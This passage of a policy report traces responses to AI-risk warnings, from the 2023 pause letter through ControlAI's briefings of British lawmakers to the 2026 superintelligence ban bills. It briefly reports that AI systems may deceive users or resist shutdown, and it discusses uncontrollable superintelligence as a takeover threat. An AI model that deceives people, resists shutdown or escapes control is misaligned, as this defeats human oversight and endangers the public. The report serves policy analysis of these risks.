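The senators spent much longer on other proposals. Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable systems. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, supported an agency. Marcus suggested safety reviews like those for new drugs. Hawley expected the companies to end up controlling any agency and wanted to let people sue the companies instead.

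Even the senators who took AI seriously were often thinking about something other than superintelligence. Blumenthal reminded Altman of his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind.

### The extinction statement

Two weeks after rejecting the pause, Altman signed a starker warning, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety announced it on 30 May in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

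The sentence mentions neither the earlier letter nor any policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. Its purpose was to "open up discussion", according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Altman's two positions suggest that rejecting the pause did not necessarily mean dismissing the danger.

Officials found the sentence easy to use. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her State of the Union speech in September 2023. She proposed an international panel of experts on AI, but not a pause.

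### The executive order and the Bletchley summit

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their systems before release. Biden signed a much broader executive order on 30 October. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages and mentions neither the letter nor a pause. Most of it instructed government agencies, but it also required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and to share the results of safety tests.

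The reporting threshold in Biden's order was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The signatories had wanted companies to stop at GPT-4's level, whereas the order let companies train systems of any size if they reported what they were doing. The reporting rules did resemble another of the letter's requests, which was to track powerful systems and large computing facilities.

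Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration did not cite the letter or propose a pause. Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test advanced AI.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The letter's signatories had given the same lack of understanding as a reason for a pause.

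Governments came closest to a pause at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

### What is left in 2026

More of the letter's milder requests have survived in Europe than in the United States:

| Request in the letter | Closest official step | Position in late 2026 |
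|---|---|---|
| Pause above GPT-4's level | None | No government has ordered one |
| Regulators dedicated to AI | EU AI Office, set up in 2024 | Still operating |
| Tracking of powerful systems | Reporting rules in Biden's order | Revoked; the AI Act has its own reporting rule |
| Outside audits | Company promises to the White House | Still voluntary, under the accord of September 2026 |
| Liability for harm | Draft EU directive from 2022 | Withdrawn in 2025 |
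| Public funding for safety research | British AI Safety Institute | Operating as the AI Security Institute |

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

Trump signed a narrower order in June 2026. It asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The review focuses on the models' hacking ability, and companies can decline to take part. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing, which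 Altman requested in 2023.

But the administration has also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, as the Congressional Research Service notes. This is closer to the moratorium on release that Marcus wanted than to the pause on training that the letter asked for. The letter's main lasting use has been as a citation, including in prohibition bills introduced in 2026.

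### Did the letter cause any of this?

The best evidence that the pause letter had some effect is the open letter from the twelve European politicians, who cited it and published their response within weeks. But the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and EU governments were already negotiating over general-purpose AI in 2022. The twelve wrote that they had reconsidered their work because powerful AI had become available to the public and was improving rapidly.

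Hawley gave a similar explanation in the Senate, saying the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". ChatGPT brought it to public attention in November 2022, four months before the letter. The companies' testimony also attracted attention. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not remember large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

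The Future of Life Institute claimed in its FAQ that the letter had generated intense media coverage and that UNESCO had used it to press governments to act faster on AI ethics. The institute was describing its own campaign, and it wrote the FAQ within days of the letter. Pew's polls show that public concern had risen by August 2023, but they can't separate the letter's effect from those of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the extinction statement.

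Daily counts of news stories and parliamentary speeches would be more useful but still hard to interpret, because GPT-4 came out about two weeks before the letter became widely known, and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* appeared at almost the same time as the letter.

The letter probably influenced the timing and wording of the European response. It may also have made extreme risks easier for officials to talk about in public. There is much less reason to credit it with Biden's order or the Bletchley summit.

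### Why the issue advanced without the pause

In Kingdon's terms, a policy window was open and the pause was one of the available proposals. Officials may have passed over it because they thought it couldn't work, because powerful people opposed it, or because milder proposals took its place.

The objections at the Senate hearing were mostly about feasibility. Blumenthal's worry about other countries would be serious for a long halt, but the institute argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Altman agreed that only a few companies could train the most advanced models, and his own company was not planning to start its next one within those six months. Booker was right that nobody could enforce a pause, but no agency existed to license AI either, and several senators were willing to create one. Altman's question about what would happen after six months was harder to answer,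 because the signatories had set no test for when the labs could safely resume.

A pause had opponents, and AI companies had commercial reasons to oppose it. The public was more favourable. In a YouGov poll in early April 2023, 69 percent of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, although the question mentioned the technology leaders who had signed the letter, which may have raised support. It is hard to say how strongly the companies would have fought a pause, because no senator at the hearing offered to write a bill for one, and the companies had little reason to lobby against a measure that was not about to pass.

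Substitution fits the documents best, because officials repeatedly accepted that there was a problem and then turned to an available or familiar measure. The European politicians added rules to a law they were already negotiating, and the senators discussed an agency like those that license nuclear plants and approve drugs. The signatories made this easier by listing milder measures alongside the pause. Marcus went further and told the senators that he had not meant the call for a pause literally.

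However, officials may have chosen milder measures because they thought a pause was unworkable, in which case the first explanation partly accounts for the substitution. Substitution also explains less about Congress than about the EU or the White House, because Congress did not pass licensing either, even though it had support from both parties and the head of OpenAI.

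## How do lawmakers respond when told that nobody can control superintelligence?

In 2023 most officials learned about AI risk from open letters, hearings and the news. Since late 2024 ControlAI, a small campaign group, has explained the risk to British lawmakers in person and then asked each of them to sign a statement. Its records are the most direct evidence of how legislators react to the warning, though the group wants its campaign to succeed and may not be impartial.

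### What lawmakers heard and what they signed

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez (2025) describes the 45-minute briefings she led for ControlAI. Most parliamentarians knew AI mainly from occasionally using a chatbot, so she began with the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and handed them the list of signatories, expecting them to trust Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies more than a stranger. She then explained how developers train AI systems. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs these systems to deceive users or resist shutdown, and that leading experts don't know how to prevent such behavior.

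ControlAI then asked the lawmakers to sign a milder text. Its *Campaign Statement* begins by repeating the experts' call to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking Britain to deliver the "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" that the Labour Party promised before winning the 2024 election.

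Lawmakers heard in the briefing that experts had no technical solution, but they signed a statement proposing a policy response that the governing party had already promised. The statement contained no call for a ban and no mention that alignment is unsolved. We therefore can't tell from the sign-ups how lawmakers treat a danger when nobody offers them anything to do about it.

### How many signed

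By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with only staff. About a third of the lawmakers signed.

García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers September 2024 to February 2026. She held more than 150 meetings in that time, including 140 first briefings, of which 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. By the end, more than 100 lawmakers had signed.

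The number of supporters reached 125 by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by the forum user lgonza and a co-author, gives these figures and calculates that 48.5 percent of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed went on to sign.

The share for the later meetings must have been higher still. If a third of the first 70 lawmakers signed and half of all 126 did, then about 40 of the other 56 signed, or roughly 70 percent. This estimate is rough because some of the first 70 may have signed later.

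García Martínez thinks support became easier to win as it grew. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find because they could not point to colleagues who already supported the campaign. The number then rose steadily to between 40 and 50. After that, supporters began introducing her to other lawmakers, and more voters wrote to their MPs. She also credits events outside the campaign, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

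Many supporters signed without a briefing, and the 48.5 percent figure excludes them. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians, which implies that about 75 signatures came from briefings and about 50 from elsewhere. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from voters. Some of the others may have signed because a colleague they trusted had done so. Such signatures help the campaign but are weak evidence of how lawmakers react to the warning itself.

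### "With the word extinction in it"

Before the campaign had many supporters, ControlAI showed the statement to several MPs and parliamentary staff. They all predicted that nobody would sign a text "with the word extinction in it". García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. Those who have since signed include a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne.

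The MPs and staff were predicting what other people would do. Each of them may have been willing to discuss extinction but assumed that colleagues would find it ridiculous. If so, the first few signatures would have corrected that false impression. The statement also made signing less risky by attributing the word "extinction" to famous experts, whom supporters could quote.

But a single signature would have disproved the MPs' and staff's prediction that nobody would sign. The 125 supporters are about 9 percent of the lawmakers who could have signed, and the word may still have put off many of the others.

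### "What can I do about it?"

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian added that someone could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. Since then, García Martínez has told lawmakers much earlier in the conversation what steps they could take, so that the subject doesn't seem discouraging or irrelevant.

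This parliamentarian had not dismissed the danger and wanted something a legislator could do rather than a technical method for aligning AI. That fits the view that officials need a policy response more than a technical solution. But this is one anecdote, and García Martínez doesn't report how many people signed before and after she changed her approach. The share who signed rose over time, but so did the number of supporters and the amount of news about AI.

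Other lawmakers doubted that governments could do anything. Some pointed out that Britain had failed even to get videos of suicides off the internet, and asked how it could manage something as powerful as superintelligence. García Martínez answered that this was a reason to act before companies released the technology. One parliamentarian thought action was unnecessary because a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. When García Martínez asked people with this view whether boards always prevent harm, she found that most became more receptive.

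### From regulation to prohibition

ControlAI changed its request as lawmakers learned more. García Martínez writes that the early meetings were meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that in later ones ControlAI could argue for prohibiting superintelligence for the foreseeable future. By then she was telling lawmakers that nobody *can* develop it safely or controllably, a stronger claim than saying nobody yet knows how.

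In December 2025, some MPs called for a ban in debates and newspaper articles, and the House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026. In September 2026, ControlAI published a bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel planned to introduce.

Sobel had proposed a more limited measure, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, in March 2026 with advice from ControlAI. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. A legislator could support this power without knowing whether anyone will ever solve alignment.

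The 125 supporters cannot all be counted as favouring a ban. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that she would regard serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails" as success. An official could provide all three without prohibiting anything.

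Lawmakers also sign more readily than they speak out. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, who all work on the campaign, report 120 supporters but only 21 public declarations about extinction or preventing superintelligence by British lawmakers they had briefed. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since some supporters never had a briefing. Still, most signatures have apparently not led to a speech or an article.

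### Comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures is a lot. They disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft.

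Three of the eight campaigns make the most useful comparisons. The People's Pledge wanted a referendum on EU membership, Zero Hour wants a climate and nature law, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. The last column below divides each yearly rate by the authors' estimate of how many staff worked on Parliament:

| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Supporters per year | Per year for each parliamentary staff member |
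|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI did well by this measure, especially since it began with no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar issue. But its lead is less clear than the authors suggest. Zero Hour may have recruited more people per staff member, depending on whether it had one or two people working on Parliament. The authors also count from December 2024, but García Martínez says ControlAI began asking for signatures that September. Counting from September gives ControlAI about 75 supporters a year, fewer than the People's Pledge.

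The campaigns also counted different things. The People's Pledge figure includes only MPs, and its 87 supporters were about 13 percent of the House of Commons. Roughly half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters are MPs, or about 7 percent of the House. The Big Ask collected signatures on a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to very little, but the campaign ended with a law.

ControlAI has had much less contact with the people who decide what the government does. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza and the co-author. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of Parliament. It has also briefed the prime minister's office. But the British government controls most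 of the parliamentary timetable, so even a hundred sympathetic backbenchers can't put a bill on the decision agenda without government support.

### Briefings in Washington

People who have briefed the US Congress also describe sympathy but little action. In May and June 2023 Akash, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. Akash and hath recall in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that few staffers laughed at the idea of extinction and many seemed worried about it. Staffers were glad somebody was working on the problem but did not plan to work on it themselves.

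About 10 percent of the offices were considering legislation. Many staffers asked Akash for a draft bill, but Akash had none. Akash later thought bringing one would have been better, because people take a visitor with draft legislation more seriously. Of the staff Akash met, only about four both cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help pass a law.

These meetings fit Kingdon's account well. The staffers accepted that there was a problem, and many wanted to see a proposal before going further. But the meetings are not a good test of how people respond to being told a problem is hopeless, because Akash usually mentioned loss of control only as one of several dangers.

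The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group founded in 2023, had a bill that would have required outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block their release. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, reported 406 meetings with Congress in less than two years. Three offices accepted the group's changes to their own bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress. The group closed in 2025 after failing to raise enough money.

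Green-Lowe found that most offices would support a bill only if they thought it could pass, and often asked what other organisations thought of it, so having a proposal ready was not enough. He also warned that Congress will often give even an unwelcome group a meeting or two because refusing would cause more offence, so the number of briefings is a poor measure of influence.

Nate Soares thinks advocates have been too timid. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner at which the other guests would say only that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. An elected official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps within three years, was a bigger worry. But the members of Congress who praised Soares's book in private would not endorse it in public. British lawmakers have been more willing to be named as supporters, but the text ControlAI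 asked them to support is much milder than Soares's book, which calls for a worldwide halt.

Soares also describes an argument with a friend who helped write SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend thought a weaker bill might have survived, but Soares thought the bill was already too weak to be believable. He argued that people who really expected AI to kill everyone would not ask companies for annual safety reports. He admits that the veto is consistent with both explanations.

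### What the sign-ups leave open

Miotti and colleagues believe that the main obstacle to a ban is that politicians haven't heard about the danger, and that one honest conversation often wins them over. The British figures partly support this, since many lawmakers signed after a single meeting. But about half of those ControlAI briefed did not sign, and the congressional staff of 2023 understood the warning but did not plan to act on it.

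The lawmakers who agreed to a briefing may also have been unusually open to the message. ControlAI has met about 150 of roughly 1,400 British parliamentarians. If the rest reacted the same way, about half of Parliament would sign, but if they refused to meet because they disliked the subject, the share could be closer to one in ten.

There was also no control group of similar lawmakers who heard a different message, so nobody can tell whether lawmakers signed because of the warning, because the statement asked for something the government had already promised, or because they liked the briefers. ControlAI now uses a statement in Canada that asks directly for a ban, but comparing sign-ups there with those in Britain would not show which explanation is right, because the countries, staff and timing also differ.

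### An experiment with legislators

A researcher could separate these explanations by assigning legislators at random to one of four briefings. All four would contain the same warning that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous. They would differ only in whether the briefer says that nobody knows how to control it, and whether the briefer proposes a ban:

| | No ban proposed | Ban proposed |
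|---|---|---|
| **Control not discussed** | A | B |
| **"Nobody knows how to control it"** | C | D |

If each letter stands for the share of legislators who ask for a second meeting, then *C* − *A* is the effect of saying "unsolved" by itself, and *B* − *A* is the effect of offering a ban by itself. The most useful result would be

$$(D - B) - (C - A)$$

which measures how far the offer of a ban changes the effect of saying "unsolved". Suppose the shares were 40 percent for *A*, 45 for *B*, 25 for *C* and 50 for *D*. Saying "unsolved" would then reduce interest by 15 points when the briefer proposed nothing, but increase it by 5 points when the briefer proposed a ban. That would be strong evidence that legislators can accept a missing technical solution if they have a policy to consider.

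Detecting a 20-point difference of this kind reliably would take about 180 legislators in each group, or more than 700 in all. ControlAI needed over a year to brief a fifth of that number of lawmakers in Britain, so researchers might find it easier to recruit American state legislators, of whom there are more than 7,000.

Researchers would have to ask every legislator to sign the same statement at the end, because a mild statement might attract more signatures than a demanding one, whatever the briefer had said. They could then use official records to count each legislator's questions and speeches about superintelligence over the next year, without relying on the campaigners' own figures. They would also have to account for legislators discussing the briefings with each other. Recording each answer before the meeting ends would help, though it would capture only a first reaction.

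A briefer could deliver all four versions without saying anything false, because *A* and *B* leave out the question of control. Two more groups could hear a proposal for compulsory safety testing instead of the ban. Their answers would show whether legislators respond to a ban in particular or would welcome any policy they could vote for.

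## What followed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence?

Nobody has run that experiment, but legislators have had a real proposal to consider since October 2025. That month, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a short statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Within a year, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament had introduced bills to prohibit it. Neither bill has become law, and neither government supports a ban.

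### The statement and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October. The signatories were more varied than those of 2023. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported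 more than 50,000 signatures soon afterwards. The statement's page now shows 71,390, over twice as many as the pause letter, though 5,000 come from a petition by another campaign group, Ekō.

The statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. At present, a company may build a more powerful system unless somebody shows that it is too dangerous. Signatories need only accept the weakest and most easily defended meaning of "unsolvable", that nobody yet knows how to do alignment, even if they don't think it is impossible or unlikely.

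Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The accuracy of that description depends on whether alignment can be solved. If researchers solve it in ten years and the public agrees to proceed, the prohibition will have worked much like drug approval. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can ever solve it, scientists should never reach the required consensus, and the prohibition would be permanent. People who disagree about how hard alignment is can therefore sign the same statement.

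Public buy-in isn't a technical condition. Voters could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, perhaps because they wanted to keep their jobs.

The statement doesn't specify how either condition would be judged, including who would declare a consensus or what share of the public would have to agree. The definition of superintelligence also varies. On the statement's page, it is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the press release it only has to outperform them at "most". A system that beat everyone at 60 percent of tasks would meet only the press release's definition.

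In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone who dislikes the current lack of regulation may want only mild rules or have no opinion about superintelligence. The 64 percent figure is more relevant, though it comes from an organisation campaigning for the policy.

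### Questions in the British Parliament

British politicians were discussing a ban within months. In a written answer on 3 December 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records. On 15 December the Labour MP Alex Sobel argued for regulation in a LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*.

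In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and seek an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked ministers when they expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. He promised to legislate "where necessary", but "without stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

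Superintelligence was therefore on the governmental agenda in Britain by February. Ministers had not dismissed the danger, but they were not about to decide anything. It is hard to attribute these exchanges to the statement, because ControlAI had been briefing British lawmakers since 2024.

### A data centre bill that quotes both texts

The clearest trace of the statement in legislation is an American bill to stop the construction of AI data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. Sanders told reporters that AI had received "far too little serious discussion" in Washington (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

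The draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) includes findings, which explain why Congress should act. The findings quote the 2023 letter's request for a six-month pause, then the 2025 statement with both of its conditions. They also quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined.

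But superintelligence is a small part of the bill's case. Of the ten warnings at the start of the findings, six are at least partly about machines replacing workers. Only Hinton's warning of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out" is plainly about extinction.

The moratorium would cover any data centre used to develop or run AI at scale. It would also cover other centres that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Existing centres could keep running but not expand. The United States would also stop exporting chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

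Construction could resume once Congress had passed laws that met a long list of demands. The government would have to approve AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the profits. New data centres would have to create union jobs without raising electricity bills or worsening climate change. Congress could meet all these demands before anyone knew how to control a superintelligent system, and solving alignment would not by itself end the moratorium.

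Sanders had therefore used the statement to support a different remedy. This fits Kingdon's account, in which people attach a new problem to a policy they can already promote. Data centres are visible and unpopular with their neighbours, so a ban on building them was easier to explain than a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't exist. Opponents also pointed to tangible effects. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a warning from the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, about lost jobs, lost tax revenue and higher costs for families.

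Sanders introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 25 March as S. 4214. Congress has not passed it.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed banning superintelligence itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The two introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September.

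According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as any AI that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could plan to destroy or disempower humanity and carry out that plan.

The sponsors' earlier definition was broader. Their summary of 3 September (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*) included systems that "match" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later wording is narrower but still does not specify which humans a system has to outperform. AI that writes and calculates better than an average adult is much less capable than AI that outperforms every expert.

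The bill's ban on superintelligence would be permanent unless a future Congress voted to repeal it. In this respect the bill is stricter than the 2025 statement, because it would prohibit superintelligence even after scientists had agreed on how to control it.

The bill would also pause work on less capable systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations. This threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty but about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's training, so the pause would start at a lower level than the one the 2023 letter requested. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who wanted to speed up AI development could try to appoint staff quickly and have them write lenient rules.

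After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of experts would advise the department.

The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. This part of the bill assumes that developers can reliably remove such abilities and confirm their removal. If they can't, the department would have to order the developers to stop using the system or to destroy it.

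People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for illegally developing a nuclear weapon. Companies could lose the right to do business. The department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide, and the United States could use export controls to support that aim.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, also supported a ban and thought catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

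### Sobel's bill and the 70 parliamentarians

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September, two weeks before the American bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill. Sobel told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how" to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that Britain should therefore not allow anyone to develop it. He did not argue that a technical solution would never be found.

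ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't compare AI with human intelligence. It is closer to the danger than a test of cognitive performance, but it is harder to check because inspectors can't safely run a direct test of whether a system could defeat the army.

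The draft therefore also restricts things that could lead to such a system:

| What the draft restricts | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Large suppliers must record who uses it and for what |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing weapons | Developers must take precautions against improving these skills |
| Research goals | AI that carries out AI research with substantial autonomy | Pursuing the goal intentionally is a crime |

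The restriction on AI research doesn't apply if a person specifies or approves the aims and methods before each important stage. A company might therefore be able to comply by having an employee approve every stage. That could be useful oversight, but it could mean very little if the employee didn't understand the research.

An individual who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. The maximum fine for a company with worldwide yearly turnover *T* would be

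$$F = \max(£18\text{ million},\; 0.10\,T)$$

so a company with a turnover of £30 billion could pay up to £3 billion, plus daily fines if it continued. Someone who built such a system on purpose could not use the benefits they expected, or a voluntary safety code they had followed, as a defence. The government would also have to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold a ministerial meeting about it every six months. Like the American bill, the draft has no clause that would end the ban once scientists knew how to control such a system.

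The wording still needs work. One clause sets a fine for breaking section 13(7), which contains a duty of the minister. The clause should apparently refer to the offence in section 13(9).

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The group's members came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others.

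These signatures are better evidence of support for a ban than those on ControlAI's earlier statement, which asked only for binding regulation. In May, 93 members of the Westminster Parliament supported that statement. More than three-quarters as many, about 5 percent of Parliament, signed the request for a ban. However, the two groups may not be the same people, and the incidents of that summer happened in between.

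*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 8 September that ministers would not support the bill but were considering narrower measures against risks to national security. Their refusal made the bill very unlikely to pass.

The bill's second reading, when MPs debate a bill's main principles, was due on Friday 13 November. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an ordinary MP make a short speech for a bill but gives the bill low priority afterwards. If MPs don't reach such a bill by 2.30pm on a Friday, a single objection can stop it from advancing that day. It is unclear whether MPs debated Sobel's bill on 13 November, but it has not become law. At the end of November, Burnham chose to seek the Manchester Compact on human control of AI before passing a British law.

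### Objections to the American bill

President Trump opposes international control of AI. At the United Nations the week the bill was introduced, he denounced what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China.

It is hard to tell from this what Trump thinks about superintelligence in the usual sense, because he had just announced that he would use the word for AI in general. His speech is clear evidence that he wants to win a race with China, but not that he has considered and rejected the claim that nobody could control a superhuman system. Sanders thought Trump was mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy.

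Others share Trump's concern about China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union and that Trump could do something similar with China. But Reagan's treaty bound both countries, whereas the bill would bind American companies immediately and leave an agreement with China to be negotiated later. The bill's sponsors would have to show that stopping first makes an agreement more likely, or that the danger justifies stopping alone.

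Another objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Besides superintelligence, it bans any system that shows one of six "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate AI research. Del Schlangen pointed out in Reason in November that a characteristic counts if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and that even possessing or funding a system that had one would be illegal. The sponsors had announced that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate AI research, so by their own description the leading models would be illegal.

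Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and it would not pause a program that only reads medical scans. But the general-purpose models that many people use every day could disappear. This is a serious problem with the text, because it gives those people a reason to oppose the bill that they would not have if it banned only superintelligence.

The sponsors have some reason to include precursors. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, regulators have to prevent one from being built, which means restricting less capable systems. The British draft does this too, though it mostly requires precautions against improving dangerous skills rather than banning every system that has one. The American bill could set a limit for each characteristic, as the cluster munitions treaty did for the weight of a submunition.

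Schlangen also objected that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This objection is weaker because hardly anyone sets out to build an uncontrollable machine. A law that punished only those who did would miss the people Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most.

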